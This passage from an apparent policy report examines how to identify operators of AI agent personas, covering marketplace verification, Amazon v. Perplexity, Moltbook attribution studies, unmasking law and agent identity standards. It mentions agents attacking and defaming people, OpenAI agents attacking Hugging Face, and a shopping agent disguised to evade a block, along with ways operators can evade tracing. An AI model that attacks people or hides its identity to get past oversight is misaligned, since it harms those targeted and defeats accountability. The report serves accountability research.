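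These requirements would not apply to sales by Odile Finch, the agent that sells $20 game files, because the Act covers only tangible goods and a marketplace need not count downloads. If the student behind Odile had her sell printed booklets at the same price instead, 200 sales would bring in only $4,000. The marketplace would not have to verify him until the 250th sale, and buyers would not have a right to see his name until sales reached about 1,000 a year.

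Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It has no minimum number of sales and covers services and digital content as well as goods. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must also obtain any trade register number and a promise to sell only what EU law allows. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable and complete, and must show buyers the trader's name and contact details.

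The article has two large gaps. It exempts marketplaces run by small businesses, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of no more than €10 million. It also applies only to traders, people who sell as part of a business or profession. The student could say that Odile is a hobby, though this would become harder to believe as the sales added up.

A persona could not honestly pass either check, because it has no passport, tax number or bank account. The student could pass by giving his own details and using Odile Finch as the name of the shop. The checks would then work as intended, because the marketplace would know whom to pursue for a refund even if the buyer did not.

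A dishonest operator could use a stolen identity, a forged document, or a company with a hired director. AI image generators make it easy to fake a photograph of a passport, so a marketplace that only looks at an uploaded picture may accept it. A bank account in a matching name is harder to fake because the bank has done its own checks. The operator also needs a way to receive money, and tracing the payment may lead to a real person when the documents do not.

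### Amazon v. Perplexity

Marketplaces also have rules for agents that buy. In February 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents" and other software that places orders without human review, unless eBay permits it. Amazon (2025) wrote to the AI company Perplexity that its conditions require every AI agent in its store to act transparently.

The letter concerned Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Its built-in AI assistant can log in to a shopper's Amazon account, find a product and buy it. Amazon noticed this in August 2025 and accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. When Amazon blocked Comet, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past the block, according to PPC Land's report on the complaint. Amazon sued that November.

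Amazon says it must be able to recognise agents to protect its customers. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon points out that tools like Comet can act inside password-protected accounts. Perplexity has argued that an assistant acting on a shopper's instructions has the same permissions as the shopper and does not have to identify itself.

In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop making purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on 4 August.

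The decision depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions about where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

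The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but stresses that it is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law.

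The ruling makes it unlikely that an agent like Comet breaks hacking law by not identifying itself, but it doesn't decide whether a shopping agent must do so. Goldman's comment on McCarthy's article quotes a footnote in which the court added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms for users. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a software company does for its users, and thinks a company that does too much could become the one legally responsible.

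A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat Nadia as the person who accessed a site, because her agent runs on her own computer, much as Comet does. An iLands agent runs on its host's machines, which contact other sites directly, so the argument that worked for Perplexity would be much weaker for PawLogic.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the judges believed, it may be able to revive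 its hacking claim.

The people who clearly agreed to Amazon's contractual conditions are its customers, and Amazon will not want to sue them. To win a claim against Perplexity based on those conditions, it would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them or had wrongly led customers to break them.

Amazon can also block an agent. The day before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use the details without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, a commercial objection that has little to do with safety.

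Amazon's safety argument is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but not to block the ones that do. Developers have little reason to label their agents if the store will use the label to block them. Comet and Muse also use the shopper's own account, so Amazon already knows whom the agent is acting for, which people dealing with a persona usually don't know. If an agent orders forty lamps by mistake, Amazon knows whose card to charge and whom to contact.

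## Tracing an account to a person

Someone harmed by a persona usually has only a name and a post, and needs to find out who operates the agent and whether that person told it to publish the post. They may learn one without the other. MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity showed that software was almost certainly posting, but didn't identify the operator. A card payment might identify an operator without revealing their instructions to the agent. The injured party needs the operator's name to sue, and needs the instructions mainly to prove fault.

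### Did a person direct the post?

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agent attribution problem and argues that an outsider can't solve it for a single post. The paper gives each post p a hidden variable, z_p, which is 0 if the agent produced the post on its own and 1 if a person directed it. The outsider sees only the text, the time, the community where it appeared, and the votes and replies. Any post that an agent might write unprompted could also have come from an operator's private instruction, so both values of z_p fit what the outsider sees. A better detector wouldn't help, because the missing evidence is in the operator's files.

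The argument rules out certainty, but one explanation can still be much more likely than the other. Shambaugh made this kind of judgment when he estimated a 75% chance that MJ Rathbun acted without direction. A civil court generally needs to decide only what is more likely than not. The argument also depends on nobody being able to see the instructions. A court can order an operator to hand over SOUL.md and the message logs, but only once it knows who the operator is.

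Zerhoudi and colleagues allow an exception for very fast reactions. If an agent publishes 400 words about a surprise announcement eight seconds after it appears, no person had time to read the news and send an instruction, so the agent probably reacted by itself. A slow reaction doesn't show whether a person was involved, and even a fast one rules out only instructions given after the event. An operator could have told the agent in advance, for example, to attack anyone who rejected its code.

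### What regular posting can show

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) looks at whole accounts instead of single posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments will make the intervals less even. The paper measures this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean.

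Suppose an account's gaps are 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 minutes. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.02. Another account has gaps of 5, 240, 12, 600 and 43 minutes. Its mean is 180 and its standard deviation is about 227, so its coefficient is about 1.26. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed, so the first account would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

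Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted the five times the method requires. By Li's thresholds, 15.3% of these were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were mixed. *When Agents Talk* cites this estimate as evidence of human involvement in most active accounts, but the estimate covers fewer than one in five of the sampled agents. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

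Moltbook shut down over its unsecured database, and every operator then had to reconnect their agent. Li used this as a check, expecting the accounts that people were actively running to come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

This support is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite result, that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. It also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but its start and end times are about 68 hours apart. And an operator who reconnected an agent promptly may then have left it to write without direction.

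The shutdown could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown, with 20 four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours, would have a coefficient of about 1.4 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap that the shutdown caused. In windows of about three days, the share of autonomous accounts ranged from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart, so the result depends heavily on the period chosen.

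*Autoreflection* accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but points out that an automated agent may also post irregularly for many ordinary reasons. It may answer a mention, retry after a site refuses a post, or start up and decide not to post. Its user may close the laptop or run out of credit. Speed can be better evidence than regularity. An agent called eudaemon_0 published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart, so software must have submitted them. Moltbook still briefly suspended the agent for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI.

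Li's method measures when posts appear, so an operator can defeat it by controlling the timing. If a person writes the posts by hand and a script publishes one every four hours, the account would look autonomous. Adding random delays to an unattended agent would make it look human-influenced.

Timing may be more useful for connecting accounts with each other. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's early data, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which is some evidence against this. If an investigator identified the owner of one account, the timing would be a reason to ask about the others.

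### The owners of Moltbook's agents

The unsecured database also gave outsiders a rare look at a platform's ownership records. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the database linked about 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 owners, an average of roughly 88 each. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so a short script could create thousands of agents. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February. Of those, 84.9% had a linked X account.

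The owner records contained an X handle, a display name and in some cases an email address. These can lead to a person, but many of the X accounts reveal little. Li found that 30.9% of the owner accounts had no followers, and *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 71.1% of the accounts behind agents had a default picture and no biography.

Other owners are easy to reach without legal power. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied the people behind Moltbook agents. Of 30,076 regularly active agents, 2,525 had both a user the researchers could identify through X and enough weeks of data for the study. The researchers contacted some of these users through X or public contact details, interviewed 11 and surveyed 53.

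Strangers could take over any agent on Moltbook, so some of the site's early posts are poor evidence against the agents' owners. Wiz showed that it could also rewrite existing posts. Moltbook fixed the last of these security holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. If an agent's account published something defamatory before then, its owner could plausibly say that a stranger wrote it.

Agents can also reveal who owns them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents tended to resemble their own owners in topics, values, mood and style. Of these agents, 34.6% had revealed personal information about their owners, sometimes including health or money problems. A patient reader might identify an anonymous operator from such details. But the researchers started with known pairs and did not try to find an unknown owner among many people, which is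 much harder. An amateur who guesses wrong could turn a lot of anger on an innocent person.

### Who has the records

More reliable evidence is usually in companies' private records. The table shows where an investigator might look.

| Record holder | Useful records | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Sign-up email, internet addresses, login times | The email is disposable, or the address belongs to a rented server |
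| Agent host or server company | Billing details, logins, perhaps the agent's files | The customer gave a false name |
| Internet provider | Who had a given internet address at a given time | The subscriber may not be the operator |
| Model provider | Account and billing details, perhaps text sent to and from the model | The logs may be gone, or the operator used several providers |
| Payment firm | The person or company behind a card or bank account | The operator paid from a private cryptocurrency wallet |

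Payment records are often the best way to trace an account to a person, because banks check their customers' identities. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls a link between an AI's act and a human "thin" identity, and compares it with the Know Your Customer rules that require those checks.

The café owner would have to search for Tessa Marlow's operator in stages. The social network could give her the throwaway email address and the IP address the agent posted from. If the IP address belonged to a server company, she would have to ask that company who rented the machine, and then perhaps ask a payment firm whose card paid for it. Each stage takes time and adds legal fees, and any of these companies may delete its logs before she reaches it.

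The model provider may have the best record of what the agent was doing, but it can't easily tell which of its many sessions led to a particular post. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face could see the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. The attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the two events were connected only when the two investigations met.

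Chocron and colleagues propose using a marker to connect the two sets of records. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would place a distinctive code where the agent will read it, then record the time. Model providers would search their logs from around that time for the code, and the provider that found it could identify the account. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade it.

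An operator could evade it by having another program reword all input before it reaches the model. Against such operators, the authorised body would use a secret combination of ordinary features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and way of talking. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from a list of 30, so the operator would struggle to guess which ones to remove. Removing all 30 would also remove information the agent needs for its work.

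A marker planted today can't trace a post from last month, but any long, distinctive text that the agent must have read could serve the same purpose. Shambaugh's comment rejecting MJ Rathbun's code might have worked if the model providers had kept their logs and agreed to search them. Several providers would have had to search, because the operator switched between them, and a match might have identified another customer whose software had read the same public page.

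### When an American court will unmask someone

Companies rarely give a customer's details to a stranger. In the United States, an injured party can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2013), claimants once filed thousands of these lawsuits a year to identify internet users, and courts enforced the subpoenas almost automatically.

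A New Jersey appeals court made it harder to trace an account to a person in *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3* (2001). The software company Dendrite had sued four people over posts on a Yahoo message board. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court let Dendrite seek the names of two who were current or former employees, but not the name of John Doe 3. The appeals court upheld that refusal because Dendrite had not shown that his posts harmed the company.

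Under the *Dendrite* test, the claimant must try to notify the anonymous speaker, if necessary by posting on the same message board. The claimant must also identify the exact statements at issue, show that they could support a valid claim, and produce evidence for each element of that claim. If the claimant meets these requirements, the judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need to disclose the speaker's name.

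The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). A town councillor and his wife had sued over anonymous posts about him on a local website. According to a brief on the site of the digital rights group EFF, the couple first obtained the posters' internet addresses, which all belonged to Comcast, and then subpoenaed the cable company for the names. Comcast told the posters, and one of them, "Proud Citizen", objected.

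The court kept the requirement to notify the speaker but dropped the separate weighing of interests. It held that a claimant needs enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge rejects claims the evidence can't support. It also excused public figures from proving actual malice at this point, since they can hardly show what an unknown person was thinking. The councillor still lost, because the court decided readers would take the posts as opinion.

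Other courts vary the test. Maryland's highest court endorsed *Dendrite*, including the weighing of interests, according to a summary by Maryland Courts. Brooks Pierce's *The Constitutionalist* explains that the District of Columbia's appeals court left out the weighing and required only evidence within the claimant's control.

The café owner should pass any of these tests. She can quote the claim that eleven guests were poisoned, show that nobody fell ill, and produce the cancelled bookings. She can't yet prove how carelessly Tessa's operator behaved, but a sensible court would not expect that without the logs. Shambaugh would find it harder to unmask MJ Rathbun's operator, because so much of the attack was opinion.

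When the speaker is an agent, the notice that must be sent to the speaker may not reach a person. A notice under Tessa's post would probably reach the agent first, and the agent might answer it without telling anyone. A notice from the server company to its paying customer is more likely to reach a person.

A subpoena may also produce a name but not the agent's instructions. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally prevents email and online storage companies from giving the contents of a customer's messages to a private litigant, though they may disclose account details. It is unclear how far the law covers text that an agent sends to a model. Once the café owner has a name, she can demand the files and logs directly from the operator.

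### Europe's closest equivalent

In the EU, each country's own law determines when a victim can get the name of someone who posts anonymously. Article 10 of the Digital Services Act sets out what official orders for user information must contain, but such an order can require only information the service already has.

The closest equivalent to *Dendrite* comes from the European Court of Human Rights. It is not an EU court, but its judgments bind every EU country in cases against that country. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper to give politicians and a political party the details of people who had posted hostile comments on its website. The Human Rights Court found that this violated the newspaper's freedom of expression because the Austrian courts had not properly weighed the commenters' anonymity against the politicians'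 interests.

That judgment requires courts to weigh the interests but does not impose *Dendrite*'s list of steps. In Germany, the victim of certain unlawful posts, including criminal defamation, can ask a court to order a platform to disclose a user's registration details. If Tessa's operator had invented those details, the order would do very little to identify the operator.

### Models that leave no outside logs

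Chocron and colleagues' scheme does not cover operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines, because then no model provider has logs. Renting an open model from a service such as OpenRouter does leave logs. The largest open models are too big for most home computers, so many people who want to run one must rent a server, and the server company has a billing record.

Suppose Nadia runs both Daniel Roux and its model on a computer in her flat in Lyon. The social network still has her internet address, and her internet provider knows whose line it is, so running the model locally doesn't hide her name. But no model provider has a copy of what Daniel read and wrote. If Daniel accuses a city councillor of taking bribes, the evidence of whether Nadia told it to may exist only in files she can delete. Courts can penalise someone for destroying evidence once a lawsuit is likely, but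 Nadia might have set her computer to delete the logs every night long before anyone complained.

A more careful operator could also hide the internet address and avoid traceable payments. The investigation may then depend on a mistake, such as the agent mentioning its owner's employer.

### The case for letting operators stay anonymous

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. A hospital nurse, for example, might have an agent publish her accounts of dangerous staff shortages. The hospital could sue for defamation, obtain her name, fire her and drop the case. If the court was wrong to disclose her name, it couldn't reverse the mistake as it could with a payment. Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018) found that most courts hesitated to let companies use legal process to unmask their critics.

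It is less clear that this protection should extend to posts nobody chose to write. An operator who says "the agent wrote it and I never read it" to avoid blame has a weaker claim that disclosure would interfere with their own speech. The operator could answer that setting up an outspoken agent is itself a way of speaking. No court is publicly known to have ruled on this argument.

Asking for evidence before disclosure is still a sensible rule for agents. It would protect the nurse if her reports were true, and it would not block the café owner's claim. A judge who is unsure can order a company to preserve its records while the operator responds through a lawyer, or allow only the claimant's lawyers to see the name at first. The café owner could then pursue her claim while the operator's name stayed private until a court decided whether the post was defamatory.

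## Technical proposals for identifying agents

To find Tessa Marlow's operator, the café owner would have to combine records that several companies keep for their own purposes. Engineers have proposed more direct methods, in which an agent carries evidence of where it comes from and a website checks that evidence before dealing with the agent. Nearly all of these proposals use public-key signatures.

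A signer creates a matching pair of very large numbers, called keys, and keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common method, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and everyone works with remainders after dividing by 33. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384 and leaves a remainder of 16. The receiver raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096 and leaves 4, so the signature matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to 5, the signature would not match. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are too large to factor with any publicly known method. In practice, the signer first reduces the message to a short fingerprint called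 a hash and signs that.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the message. Someone else has to vouch for the key holder's identity, and the proposals differ mainly in who does this.

### IDs for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would contain a unique identifier and facts about the agent, or links to them. A basic version would include documentation of the system, a list of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The company that runs the agent would issue the ID and send it whenever the agent contacts another service.

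The paper mostly treats a running copy as one user's chat session, which suits a chatbot better than a persona. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every half hour could receive 48 IDs a day if every session counted as a new copy. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, and a persona would need a similar rule.

The basic ID does not name the operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this through identity binding, which means checking who somebody is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car number plates and registries. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it when there was a legal reason to. The café owner could then go to one intermediary instead of a social network, a server company and a payment firm in turn. The paper leaves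 open who could request a name and on what conditions, so a court would probably still have to apply something like the *Dendrite* test.

Operators have little reason of their own to show an ID. Chan and colleagues expect the demand to come from governments, online services and the people or companies that agents deal with. A government could require IDs for large financial transactions. A telephone company could refuse service to agents without one, and a website could let agents with an ID skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps more slowly. They consider IDs most worthwhile where agents move money or contact people. The iLands emails would have been a good trial, because an ID that included a number for each user could have shown Jeff Sebo whether the 40 emails he received came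 from 40 users or from one.

An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the receiver, which ordinary web encryption prevents, or forge one in a company's name, which a signature prevents. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the company has to tie the ID cryptographically to each thing the agent sends.

It is harder to give an ID to an agent that no company runs. The 2024 paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so a similar service could give Daniel Roux an ID without learning that Nadia runs him.

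Some proposals also tie the ID to the agent's software. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a biometric check of the user with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with it over time, to catch an owner who builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly swaps in another. This would suit a trading bot that is supposed to stay the same, but MJ Rathbun's operator switched models routinely, and every switch would either raise an alarm or require a new registration. A fingerprint that included SOUL.md would change whenever the agent edited the file, and one that left it out would miss much of what shapes the persona's behaviour.

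### Delegation credentials

An ID describes an agent, whereas a delegation credential shows what somebody has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a delegation credential built from OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, which most internet users already rely on. OpenID Connect is behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, and OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read a traveller's bookings without the airline password.

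Suppose Ruth wants her shopping agent to buy a Dungeons & Dragons adventure. She signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token with information about her. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token that describes it. Ruth then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, such as make one purchase of up to $25 before midnight.

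The agent presents these tokens to a shop. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the permission is still valid and compares the order with the limits. It learns that an AI is placing the order, who holds the account the AI acts for, and that the account holder agreed to this kind of purchase.

South and colleagues point out that the shop would no longer have to rely on apparent authority, meaning a reasonable belief that the agent may act for Ruth. But a shop that accepted a $400 order after receiving a token with a $25 limit would struggle to argue that its belief was reasonable.

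The credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would allow it to be linked to an ordinary email account or to a stronger form of digital identity. If Ruth had signed up with a throwaway email address, the shop could verify that the owner of that address had authorised the purchase, but not who the owner was.

A person's wishes can also be difficult to turn into rules that software can enforce. Software can easily enforce a spending limit, but not a request for "something my nephew would like." Because agents do not always follow the instructions in their prompts, the paper proposes that an AI draft precise rules from the user's plain English, for the user to approve and ordinary software to enforce. But users who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

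Another drawback is the loss of privacy, because the identity provider can see which services the agent signs in to. Ruth could instead keep signed credentials in a digital wallet and show each shop only the facts it needs. That would reveal less to the provider, but companies would have to build more of the system themselves.

### Signed web requests

Websites now recognise many bots by their internet addresses or by the names the bots give, which any other bot can copy. Web Bot Auth would replace both methods with a signature on each request for a page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots, and Major works at Google.

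The agent adds three headers (lines of information) to its request. `Signature-Agent` gives the web address of the key directory, where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. `Signature` contains the signature. The website fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can then store the directory for later visits.

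If Ruth's agent runs on a company's servers, the shop learns the address of that company's key directory. The shop can then admit, slow down or block everything signed with those keys. It does not learn Ruth's name, because the draft leaves delegation to other standards and warns that a key tied to one person could be used to track them. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A bot with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another.

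Even the link between the signature and the order can be weak. The signature has to cover only the website's name and the address of the key directory. Anyone who copies such a minimal signature can reuse it on any page of the site until it expires, and the draft recommends that it expire within 24 hours. The details of an order are normally in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a hash of it. A shop with a minimal signature could therefore show that the company's key had signed something for its site that day, but not that the agent had ordered forty copies instead of one.

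A company whose key is stolen can remove it from the directory, but websites may continue to accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example directory. If PawLogic signed for all its agents with one key, a website could only block all iLands agents or none. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that a company wants others to tell apart.

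Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group was supposed to submit its authentication method for approval by 30 April 2026. The draft by Meunier and Major, dated 1 September 2026, was still with the working group. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The early request to form the group, on IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, left most "agentic" uses out of its scope because they were more uncertain and complex. Some companies already use Web Bot Auth, and the draft includes advice for websites that still receive signatures in an older format.

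Such a signature would have addressed Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's disguised browser, but would also have made the browser easier to block. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website admit the bots it wants and limit their traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. The system would protect Ruth from shops that want to profile her, but a shop she had cheated would learn nothing about her from it.

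### Payment credentials

Payment companies have a more immediate reason to want evidence, because someone has to bear the loss when a customer denies authorising a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's permission in signed statements called mandates. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a hash ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and that the protocol returns a receipt. In the version Google first announced, an intent mandate set the conditions for a purchase the customer would not be there to approve, and a cart mandate recorded the customer's approval of particular goods at a particular price. Ruth's agent would need an intent mandate to buy the adventure while she slept.

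Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, deals with the earlier stage when an agent arrives at a merchant's website. The agent signs its messages, using the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, so that the merchant can tell a shopping agent Visa recognises from a malicious bot. A merchant could use Visa's protocol to recognise the agent and Google's to check what the customer allowed.

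A validly signed mandate can still lead to overspending if an agent uses it twice. Suppose two copies of Ruth's agent each find a $20 adventure and present the same $25 mandate at the same moment. Each order is within the limit, but together they cost $40. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that extends Google's protocol so that each mandate works only once. *Provable Authority* itself proposes reserving the money against the customer's total limit before the purchase.

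A mandate is also no evidence that the goods match their description. If the hash covers the seller's listing, Ruth can use it to show that a copy of the listing is genuine, and so prove what the seller promised. But somebody must have kept a copy, because nobody can reconstruct the listing from the hash.

### Certifying people instead

Personhood credentials certify people rather than agents. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe them in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from it. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website receives a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same on later visits, so websites cannot combine their records of that person. The issuer cannot see where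 holders use their credentials.

Such credentials would let a social network limit each person to one account, or to a few agents, without learning anyone's name. With a limit of ten agents per person, nobody could have registered thousands of agents on Moltbook. The Zurich researchers would have needed to borrow credentials to run dozens of accounts on r/ChangeMyView. A network could also ban the person behind an abusive agent and recognise them if they tried to return. Someone with credentials from several issuers could get around the limit if the network accepted all of them.

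The credential does not show who or what writes the posts, since Nadia could open an account with hers and let Daniel Roux use it. South and colleagues would combine proof of personhood with delegation, so that an agent could enter a space meant for people by proving that a verified person had sent it. This would help a network control how many agents join, but the café owner would learn only that Tessa Marlow has a human operator, which she could have guessed.

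### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose all these schemes are in use and Ruth's agent finds a $20 file on a marketplace, sold by Odile Finch and falsely advertised as containing twelve maps. The student who runs Odile uses an agent host, and Odile shows an ID that names the host and lists no past incidents.

Ruth's agent signs its request to the marketplace and presents her delegation token. The marketplace checks both and sees that $20 is within her limit. The agent then presents a payment mandate, the payment company approves it, and the marketplace sends a receipt and the file. The next morning Ruth opens the file and finds five pages with no maps.

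The table shows the evidence each scheme leaves. The last column covers a different case, in which the file was fine and Ruth falsely told her bank that she had never authorised the purchase.

| Scheme | Record | Whom Ruth can name if the file is bad | Whom the student can name if Ruth won't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Both agents' IDs | Odile's host | The company that runs Ruth's agent |
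| Delegation credential | Ruth's signed permission | Nobody, unless Odile also showed one | Ruth, as her identity provider knows her |
| Web Bot Auth | The key directory's address in the marketplace's log | Nobody | The company that runs Ruth's agent |
| Payment mandate | The mandate and the receipt | The seller named on the receipt | Ruth, through the payment company |
| Personhood credential | Proof that a person is behind each account | Nobody | Nobody |

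The receipt is Ruth's best evidence, as it would be if she had bought the file herself. If it names the marketplace or the student as the seller, she knows who to ask for a refund. If it names only Odile Finch, she has to ask the host or the payment company who operates Odile.

The student is much better off. The marketplace can produce Ruth's signed permission and the mandate, and her bank can check both. Most of these schemes identify a buyer's agent to a shop, because shops and payment companies worry about unknown agents placing orders. They do less for a buyer worried about an unknown agent selling things.

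Sellers' agents could also use the technology to prove to buyers whom they represent. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that each do this before they process a claim. Odile could likewise show a delegation credential from the student, and Ruth's agent could refuse to buy from any seller's agent without one. A marketplace could require these credentials with a single rule, which would help cheated buyers more than signatures on their own requests would.

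### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents use any of these methods. Most products in the *AI Agent Index* had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, even though this requires only a sentence of text and no cryptography.

Many companies cannot tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share a key, the login records do not show which one deleted a customer's file. The organisations were 82% confident that they could govern their agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Gravitee sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its survey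 of organisations does not cover hobbyists.

NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it covers how agents should prove their identity, how systems should decide what each agent may do, and how to keep evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action. It also covers prompt injection and governance. As of April, it offered no guidance that a company could put into practice. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which also began in February, is meant to produce standards that let different companies' systems work together.

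Other standards are also incomplete. One IETF draft combines several existing methods into a full identity system for agents, but in April its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

*AI Identity* lists five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- A credential cannot show whether the agent is pursuing its owner's aims or an attacker's.
- When agents pass work to other agents, no widely used system can prove which person authorised the last step.
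- Several copies of an agent can use the same credential, and a hijacked agent keeps its valid one.
- Organisations set rules for agents they cannot see, and strict rules can push people to use unregistered ones.
- Checking signatures and more elaborate proofs for huge numbers of agents may cost too much computing time and energy.

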